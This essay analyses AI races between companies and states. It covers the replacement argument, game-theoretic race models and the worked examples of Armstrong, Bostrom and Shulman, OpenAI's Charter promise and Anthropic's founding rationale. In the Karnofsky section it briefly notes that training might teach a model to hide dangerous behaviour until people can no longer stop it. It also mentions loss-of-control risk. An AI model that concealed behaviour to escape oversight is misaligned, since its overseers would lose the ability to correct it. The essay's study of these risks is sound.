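# AI races between companies and states, and whether less careful rivals make leading developers' safety work more valuable

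## The claim about less careful rivals, and what it takes to test it

An AI race is a competition in which being first is valuable enough that developers give up some safety for speed. The competitors are frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists this competition as a risk because hurried developers are more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

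Companies in the AI race often defend taking part by pointing to their rivals. They argue that someone will build powerful AI whatever any single company decides, and that some of the builders will take fewer precautions than today's leaders or want the technology for worse purposes. They conclude that the leaders' safety work and their staying ahead both matter more than they would if all the competitors were careful.

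Anthropic, the US maker of the Claude models, makes one version of this claim in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. It argues that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others went ahead without strong ones, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen, but the argument already has practical consequences. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has presented its more ambitious safety measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to following alone.

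The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also made the argument in political terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that declining to build the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

### The parties and the basic terms

The leading US companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They compete with other US companies, such as Meta and the AI division of SpaceX, and with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes the two governments' positions before a September meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Trump had repeatedly said that the nation leading in AI "wins". The United States accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and China accused the United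 States of trying to build a monopoly.

A lower-integrity actor is a developer or state that others expect to take fewer precautions, keep fewer promises or put AI to worse uses than the leading developers. Judging whether a given company or government fits this definition requires evidence, and published safety documents are weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such risk management was still voluntary. The definition also covers different faults, so actors who fit it may use the same safety work differently. A careless company may gladly adopt an inexpensive method for making its models reliable, but a government that wants AI for repression may use that method to repress people more effectively.

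The speed, money or performance that a developer gives up by taking precautions is usually called the safety tax. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists testing, research into social effects, delayed release and declining to build some products as examples of such precautions. It also explains how the tax can set off a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because the others do or may do so. One company cuts its testing and improves its expected place in the race. Its competitors then cut theirs to recover, and everyone ends up in roughly the same position as before, with a more dangerous product.

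Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. In AI, a larger share of the danger from one developer's speed falls on everyone else. This share is the hazard externality (economists call a cost that falls on others an externality). As Askell and colleagues acknowledge, the whole analysis holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. In many markets latecomers do better, because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes.

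A developer's lead over a rival is normally measured as the number of months the rival needs to reach the developer's current capability. Some people hope that the race to the bottom can be replaced by a race to the top, in which one developer's good practice pushes others to match it.

### Three claims that people run together

The argument about less careful rivals contains three separate claims:

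1. Most of the danger from advanced AI comes from rivals of the leading developers.
2. The danger from rivals makes a leading developer's safety work more valuable.
3. The leading developer should therefore stay ahead.

Even if rivals are the main source of danger, the leader's safety work may not remove much of it. The work has to reach the rivals' systems or protect the people those systems might harm. Similarly, a hospital with spotless hygiene does not help patients at a filthy hospital across town unless the staff there copy its methods or its own doctors treat the patients who get infected.

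Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names several such routes. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Good practices attract talented staff, which puts pressure on competitors to match them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. Detailed public accounts of risk can improve oversight. These routes are plausible, but the evidence about recruits is one executive's recollection of how other firms reacted, and the routes seem more likely to influence rivals who hire from the same pool of researchers than to influence a foreign state. A leader also adds little to the world's safety by being the first to do safety work that every company would have paid for anyway to protect its brand or avoid lawsuits.

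Staying ahead needs a further argument, because a company in second place can publish safety research too. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works without the lead, though less powerfully. He also concedes the main drawback, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The argument also requires the leader to use its lead for safety at some point. Anthropic has promised something similar. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

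A lead may also change how careful everyone is. It seems to make the leader more careful and its rivals less so. Askell and colleagues note that the front-runner in a long-running technology race has less reason to trade safety for speed as the gap to second place grows. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged in a laboratory game were more likely to choose the unsafe option. People playing a simplified game are weak evidence about companies with boards and regulators, but the result is enough to show that a leader's extra safety margin can come with more reckless behavior by a rival.

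For states, the case for leading in AI goes beyond preventing accidents. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. On this view, a dictatorship would be a threat even if its AI were perfectly reliable. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

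### Three ways in which danger adds up

Whether worse rivals raise or lower the value of a leader's precautions depends on how the dangers from several developers combine.

If the first developer to build an AI far more capable than humans ends the contest, a less careful rival does not make the leader's precautions more valuable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption in its model of two competing states, where the chance of losing control depends only on the winner's level of safety. The leader's precautions then reduce danger in proportion to the leader's chance of winning, however careless the rival is. A more careless rival does make winning more valuable. Each month the leader spends on safety therefore becomes riskier, because it gives a more dangerous competitor time to finish first. Under this assumption, the claim about less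 careful rivals supports haste better than it supports safety work.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own system, which would change both the risk and each side's best strategy. Askell and colleagues also consider it speculative that AI development has a definite finishing line, and say the race may never end, with companies simply trying to stay ahead.

**Every system must be safe.** In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer used the name "weakest link" for cases where everyone gets only as much of a shared good as the smallest contributor provides. For example, if landowners each build a stretch of the sea wall around an island, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, and raising a higher one doesn't keep anyone dry. AI follows this rule if a single unsafe system anywhere is enough to cause the disaster, for instance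 by helping someone make a biological weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this possibility, warning that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

Under the weakest-link rule, a worse rival makes the leader's own precautions less valuable, since they help only if every other system also turns out safe. Measures that make the least careful developers safer become more valuable, such as a safety method cheap enough for a careless company to use, or a limit on speed or safety standard that binds every competitor. A lead does little good by itself, because a dangerous system can come second and still do its damage.

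**The best tools protect everyone.** Under Hirshleifer's other rule, "best shot", the largest individual contribution sets the amount of a good for everyone. The research group AI Impacts (2016) used the economist Scott Barrett's example of asteroid defence, in which one country that can deflect the asteroid saves the rest. It put the technical problem of making advanced AI safe in the same category. It put countries holding back from a race in a different category, "mutual restraint", where each has to refrain from something and enforcement is hard.

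The best-shot rule is the strongest ground for saying that worse rivals make a leader's work more valuable. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If so, more carelessness elsewhere increases the need for those tools, and a capability lead helps because a defender needs tools at least as good as the attacker's. But a safety method protects nobody from a rival that declines to use it, so solving the technical problem once doesn't protect everyone the way deflecting an asteroid would. Defensive tools must also exist before the attack, reach the people who need them and work against the particular threat, and patching software is easier than stopping an epidemic. Sharing the tools is delicate too. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* points to a tension between spreading advances in safety and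 limiting the spread of capabilities with risky military or security uses.

One rule need not cover all of AI. Engineered diseases may follow the weakest-link rule while many cyberattacks come closer to best shot, so the same company's safety work can be worth a great deal against one and very little against the other.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Rivals also respond to one another, which can be modeled with game theory. In the tables below, two companies, A and B, can each either race or hold back for the sake of safety. The number before the comma is A's payoff and the number after it is B's. Higher is better, and only how the payoffs rank matters for now.

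In the prisoner's dilemma each company does best by racing while the other holds back:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. They therefore both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Good intentions and reassuring talk don't change the payoffs, so something else has to, such as a penalty for racing.

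In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other also restrains itself:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Both companies holding back is stable, because neither gains by racing alone, but both racing is stable too. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. The obstacle is mistrust. A company convinced that its rival is reckless will race even though it would rather not, so a rival's reputation matters in its own right.

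Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation, four of which correspond to entries in the tables. It helps if both companies gain a lot when both hold back, if both do badly when both race, if a company loses little by holding back alone and if it gains little by racing alone. The fifth condition is trust, which changes what each side expects the other to do.

Which game do states actually face? In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the answer turns on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure the researchers chose after looking at surveys of AI experts. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions and can still win. Suppose the two are equally capable, the winner takes everything and the outcome is moderately uncertain (0.2 on the model's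 scale). The formulas then give these results:

- If the catastrophe is less than about 0.76 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race, as in the prisoner's dilemma.
- Between about 0.76 and 2.2 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above about 2.2 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

When one state has a large lead, with an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice, it pauses even against a racing rival. The state behind matches a pause only if it considers the catastrophe about 2.1 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 0.76 times at parity. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game, because the leader has room to be cautious while the follower sees racing as its last chance. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but they show how a longer lead can make the leader more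 cautious and mutual restraint harder to reach.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to expect that fear of catastrophe will slow a race. An AI catastrophe would harm winner and loser alike, so a developer that expects its rival to cause one anyway faces the same loss whether it waits or races. However large that loss is, it doesn't affect the developer's choice, which then depends only on the prize. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the loss does affect the choice, because a state that pauses lowers the chance of catastrophe. The two differ on whether one developer's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it.

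## 2013–2018: the first model of an AI race and the first promise to stop racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the first mathematical model of an AI race, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They worked out how much safety competing teams would give up if the first powerful AI transformed the world and every team wanted to be the one to build it. They republished the paper in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

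### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

Only the winner builds its AI. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

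The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. A team can add at most one point to its score by dropping all its precautions. That point often decides the race if capabilities range from 0 to 1, but rarely if they range from 0 to 10.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They did this for three cases, in which the teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's.

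### When every team knows everyone's capability

In this case the leader's safety, s, depends on D, the gap in capability between the leader and the second team.

1. If the second team lets the leader win, the AI works with probability s, and the second team then gets 1 − e. On average it gets s × (1 − e).
2. To overtake, the second team has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level slightly below s − D. Its own success is worth 1, so on average it gets almost s − D.
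3. Overtaking pays if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e). This simplifies to s being greater than D/e.
4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. It therefore chooses D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) models a race between teams that know each other's capabilities. The chance of disaster is 1 − D/e, where D is the top team's lead in capability over the second team and e is how much the teams mind losing to each other. This formula applies when D is smaller than e. The most capable team wins whether or not the teams race, so racing makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it.

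The enmity in step 3 is the second team's. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation would still work if teams' enmity differed. The more the follower fears the leader's victory, the fewer precautions the leader can take, whatever the leader thinks of the follower. A leader that wants room to be careful therefore has a reason to make its success less threatening to others.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended the model and derived the second team's safety, which equals the leader's safety multiplied by 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team is therefore less careful whenever there is any enmity, even though the two teams have identical values. A rival that looks like a lower-integrity actor may be less careful only because it is behind.

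### A worked example

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by the enmity (0.2/0.5 = 0.4), and the second team chooses 0.2. Both teams then score 0.4 (capability minus safety), and the more capable team wins the tie. Its safety level of 0.4 leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

The leader can't improve matters by being more careful on its own. If it raised its safety level to 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to that team, and letting the leader win would be worth 0.25, so it would overtake the leader. The chance of disaster would then rise to just over 70 percent.

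The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None (gap 0.2, enmity 0.5) | 0.4 | 60% |
| The gap shrinks to 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The gap grows to 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Enmity rises to 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enmity falls to 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| A third team enters with capability 0.7 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A third team enters with capability 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

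In this model, a new competitor makes the race more dangerous only if its capability is close to the leader's, but a close race is more likely with more teams. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

Both teams would gain from a rule requiring complete safety from both. The rule would slow them equally, so the leader would still win. Its average payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the second team could do even better by breaking the rule. If the leader kept to complete safety, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.8, for a payoff of almost 0.8. The rule therefore needs enforcement, even though both teams prefer it to the race.

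### Why knowing more can raise the danger

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the team also makes its AI slightly more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

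A similar calculation covers the case where each team knows only its own capability. The formulas for all three cases are below. Safety is at most 1, and the formulas for the average chance of disaster apply as long as no team reaches that limit.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
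| Everyone's capability | D/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

With two teams, and longer formulas where the limit applies, the average chances of disaster are:

| Capability range and enmity | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

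In every row, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Such a team has an average chance of winning and would put its own success at risk by cutting safety. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety because it is less likely to win.

Whether teams should know one another's capabilities is less clear. If each team knows only its own, weak teams take the risks, but the strongest team still wins. The winner is therefore dangerous only when every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as the range of capabilities widens. Adding teams can also lower the risk in this case. With capabilities ranging from 0 to 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from a close race, and two very strong teams can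 be as close as two weak ones.

The first row is the exception. With a narrow range and moderate enmity, publishing everyone's capability lowers the danger from 56 to 42 percent, because teams that would have cut corners out of fear learn that the gap is wide. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing lowers the danger more often when luck plays a part. In their model a higher score only improves a team's odds of winning, whereas in the original the highest score always wins. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

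They illustrate the dangerous kind of knowledge with the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Before the launch, the US government had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite program little urgency. The launch showed that the race was close, and the United States sped up, putting a satellite into orbit about four months later. They also cite early work on the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the US effort had become fast and secret. The Second World War could explain much of that change without the model.

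Armstrong and colleagues note that using secrecy as a remedy also makes it harder to build trust, and so harder to reach agreements.

### What the model leaves out

The model has a single prize, and the loser never builds anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests. The states then became less careful, because each state's precautions still slow it down as much as before but now affect only part of the danger. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and enmity is at its maximum, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, may choose as little as half the safety they chose before. This is evidence against the idea that a dangerous rival automatically makes a leader's precautions more worthwhile.

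Each team also chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real developers can become more cautious after a frightening test result, or less cautious after years without an accident. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) lets firms choose when to stop, and finds that if they can't observe one another well, each may continue in the hope that the others stop first.

The model also leaves out agreements, regulators and lawsuits, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and they propose building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study a related measure, a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits.

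Finally, safety in the model affects a team's progress only by slowing it, and each unit of safety slows it by the same amount. Some real precautions work this way, such as holding back a finished system for more testing. Others also make a product more reliable and easier to sell, and a company might adopt those even in a close race. The teams in the model also agree exactly on how dangerous each choice is. In practice, a team may cut a precaution because it underestimates the risk, and reducing enmity between teams wouldn't correct that mistake.

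Because of these omissions, the percentages are not forecasts. The argument about a close second is more robust, because it depends only on first place being valuable, safety precautions slowing a developer down, and a rival being near enough to overtake.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

A close second can reduce the danger by leaving the race. In the worked example, suppose a third team has a capability of 0.3. If the second team stops competing, the gap between the leader and its nearest rival grows from 0.2 to 0.5, which is enough for complete safety.

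OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

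This was an unusual promise for a company, since keeping it could mean giving up the business OpenAI had built. But the wording leaves OpenAI to judge whether the other project is close to AGI, whether that project is ahead, and whether its values and precautions are good enough. The Charter names no outside judge and gives the two-year trigger only as an example. It also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have enough influence on AGI's effects, which is a reason to keep competing until AGI is nearly built.

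The promise also doesn't apply to careless rivals. OpenAI would step aside only for a project it trusted, so a company making the same promise would never have to stop racing if it believed its competitors were less careful. That makes sense if the belief is true, because helping a reckless project could be worse than racing it. But if two companies each think the other is reckless, both can make this promise sincerely and keep racing.

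OpenAI has never announced that the condition was met. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new statement, *Our principles* (2026), which doesn't mention assisting a rival. Desmarais (2026) pointed out this omission at the time in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In the statement, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could involve several developers slowing down together, but the statement doesn't commit OpenAI to any specific action at a specific point.

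It is less clear whether the promise still formally stands. In June 2026, OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including the promise, but that month OpenAI (2026) described the five newer principles as the ones guiding its work. It had not openly withdrawn the promise or explained how it fits with the newer principles.

Meanwhile OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic, the rival that most openly presents itself as safety-conscious. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without their intense rivalry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. The point about power is a real objection to the old promise, because if the second-placed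 company joins the first, the race may become safer but one organization ends up with more power.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

The Charter was meant to change what a company would do near the end of a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were concerned with how people talked about AI long before that point. They warned that, apart from the risks of an actual race, describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They asked AI researchers to respond to these risks and looked for descriptions of AI development that would encourage collaboration.

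Talk could have this effect in an assurance game, where each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A politician who announces a race to the death gives the other side a reason to expect racing, and if that side prepares, its preparations seem to confirm the announcement. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostile talk could raise enmity, which makes the leading team less careful even if no team's capability has changed.

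Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force falsely believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing them like sausages, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four. But it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. The false belief may have started the buildup, but it can't be the only reason the buildup continued.

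Later writers have taken up the warning. In June 2026 the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge University published a collection of essays against treating AI as a contest that only one country can win. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the accuracy of the race story matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling. Some people also benefit from promoting the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation.

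The competition may be real even if some people have a motive to exaggerate it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. It is therefore hard to tell how much the rhetoric contributed to the later racing rather than just describing it. The argument is also weaker if the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would keep racing even if their expectations changed. Even then, gentler language could make it easier to negotiate an agreement with penalties.

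## 2015–2023: why some people worried about AI chose to build it

People who feared that AI could be catastrophic founded OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. They relied largely on the replacement argument, that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should build it before less careful people do. The argument has changed little since 2015, but the rival its proponents worry about has changed several times.

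### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that became public through a later lawsuit.

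Google had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before. Musk worried about who would control DeepMind's technology more than about careless engineering. Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 email in which he worried that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Better safety methods would not reduce that danger; only a different winner or a wider spread of the technology would.

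OpenAI's founders tried to provide both. OpenAI (2015) announced itself that December as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges and with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. It argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

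The founders also saw that spreading AI could be dangerous. In November 2015 Altman had sent Musk a plan, which OpenAI later published, for bylaws requiring the board's consent before the organization released any technology that might endanger humanity. On its new website, OpenAI said it wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", as MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. The sentence now appears in the announcement on OpenAI's website without the word "safely". Openness weakens a would-be monopolist but also gives careless developers new capabilities, so the right policy depends on which kind of rival is more dangerous.

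### Anthropic and the need for frontier models

Dario Amodei entered the field in 2014 and was working on AI's risks by 2016. He recalls asking himself whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the builders' choices could raise or lower the risk of disaster. In 2021 he and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic. The writer Philipp Dubach divides their founding thesis into two claims. The first was that powerful AI was coming with or without safety-minded companies, so such companies had to be at the frontier. The second, which Dubach calls the "load-bearing" claim, was about what competing on safety would achieve.

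Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) added a reason that Altman's email lacked. Even if nobody cared who finished first, Anthropic argued, safety researchers would need to work on the most capable models, for four reasons:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps supervise its own training according to written principles.
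- Researchers need to see how safety methods and problems change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Some research requires looking inside a model or retraining it, and paying to use another company's model would not be enough for that. Anthropic therefore concluded that it had to build its own.

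A company a few months behind the leader could still study most of these problems. Anthropic itself warned only about careful researchers working with systems "far behind the frontier".

Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. To limit this, it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable. It also held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022, and used it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

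The delay did not prevent a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, after what one person described to Inside Retail as a sudden demand to ship it in two weeks. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history and upset the plans of much larger companies. Anthropic then took about three years to catch up. Supporters of the replacement argument can point out that one company's restraint only changed who went first. But the episode also shows how much a careful company may lose by holding back, and why it might be reluctant to do so again.

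Anthropic's case for its own work depended on how hard the safety problem is. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods are already nearly sufficient, so a catastrophic failure is unlikely whoever builds the technology. Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenario, where safety takes a large scientific effort. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people. Anthropic's role would then be to prove this and "sound the alarm", so that the world could prevent dangerous AI from being built.

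The replacement argument works only in the intermediate scenario. If safety is easy, the rival's AI will probably be safe too, and if safety is impossible, the careful company's AI is as dangerous as anyone's. Anthropic said it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had enough evidence against it. It didn't say what result would lead it to raise the alarm, and it warned that the signs might appear suddenly and be hard to spot.

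### Karnofsky's minefield

Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) described a dilemma for anyone close to building very powerful AI. Holden Karnofsky was a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that supported work on AI risk. He wrote that a developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, while one that moves too slowly may let someone less cautious build such AI first. He compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the runners.

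Karnofsky did not conclude that the most careful runner should sprint. He hoped that cautious developers and governments would together be strong enough to contain incautious ones, either by stopping them from releasing dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Containment might require powerful AI, so he thought cautious actors couldn't simply abstain. But staying ahead was only one of six kinds of action he recommended:

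1. Work out how to make AI systems safe.
2. Measure how dangerous they are, and demonstrate the danger to others.
3. Avoid races, for example through deals or mergers between developers.
4. Share safety methods widely, but keep some information from incautious actors.
5. Monitor the world for dangerous projects and stop them.
6. Use powerful AI defensively, and only once there is good reason to think it safe.

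His advice on sharing information was more cautious than OpenAI's had been in 2015. An impressive demonstration might persuade governments to act, but it might also spur an incautious developer to race harder. Theft was also a problem, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has in effect stolen the model and may be much less careful than its builder.

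Karnofsky also doubted that markets would reward enough caution. Making an AI safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it reliably safe, because training might teach a model to hide dangerous behavior until people can no longer stop it. He wrote that even if making an AI reliably safe took only 10 percent more effort, the situation would be nerve-racking, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

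Karnofsky described two companies that would each love to move slowly, but each fears that the other will build powerful AI first and be less careful. He used nearly identical sentences for both, which brings out a weakness in the replacement argument, because the companies can't both be right that the other is less careful.

By July 2025 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, and he gave a less hopeful account of what developers want. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he rejected the common picture of AI as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that some developers would rather race than have everyone slow down. If he is right, an agreement is harder to reach than either of the standard games suggests. He also argued that Anthropic was managing to walk a "thin line" while racing to win.

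### Five routes from one company's safety to everyone's

The founders' reasons imply five ways in which a leader's safety work could reduce the danger from other developers.

1. **Taking the place of a worse winner.** This is the replacement argument in its pure form, and it works only if the careful company wins.
2. **Publishing methods.** Competitors are most likely to copy a safety technique if it also makes their products better. Anthropic pointed out that techniques for making models honest and helpful are often economically valuable.
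3. **Setting norms.** Customers as well as job candidates can press a company's competitors to match a good practice. Anthropic (2023) wanted its Responsible Scaling Policy to be "exportable" in this way.
4. **Informing law.** A frontier developer can give legislators evidence of danger and show them which tests are feasible. Law can reach companies that would never copy a good example, though only within a government's jurisdiction.
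5. **Defending against misuse.** Karnofsky suggested that safe AI could find and fix security holes before dangerous AI exploits them. A dangerous system would also find it harder to make money or gain allies if it had to compete with safe systems of similar power.

When Amodei restated Anthropic's strategy in November 2026, he separated the first route from the others. The race to the top, he wrote, means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. It "does not mean rushing" to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. On this account, Anthropic could succeed without winning a final race, as long as other developers copied its precautions.

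But Amodei still applies the replacement argument to authoritarian states, which don't compete with Anthropic for staff and customers in the same way.

Anthropic also still uses the argument about companies. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, Askell and Carlsmith use the argument to defend the company's existence, which they call "a calculated bet".

### A worked example

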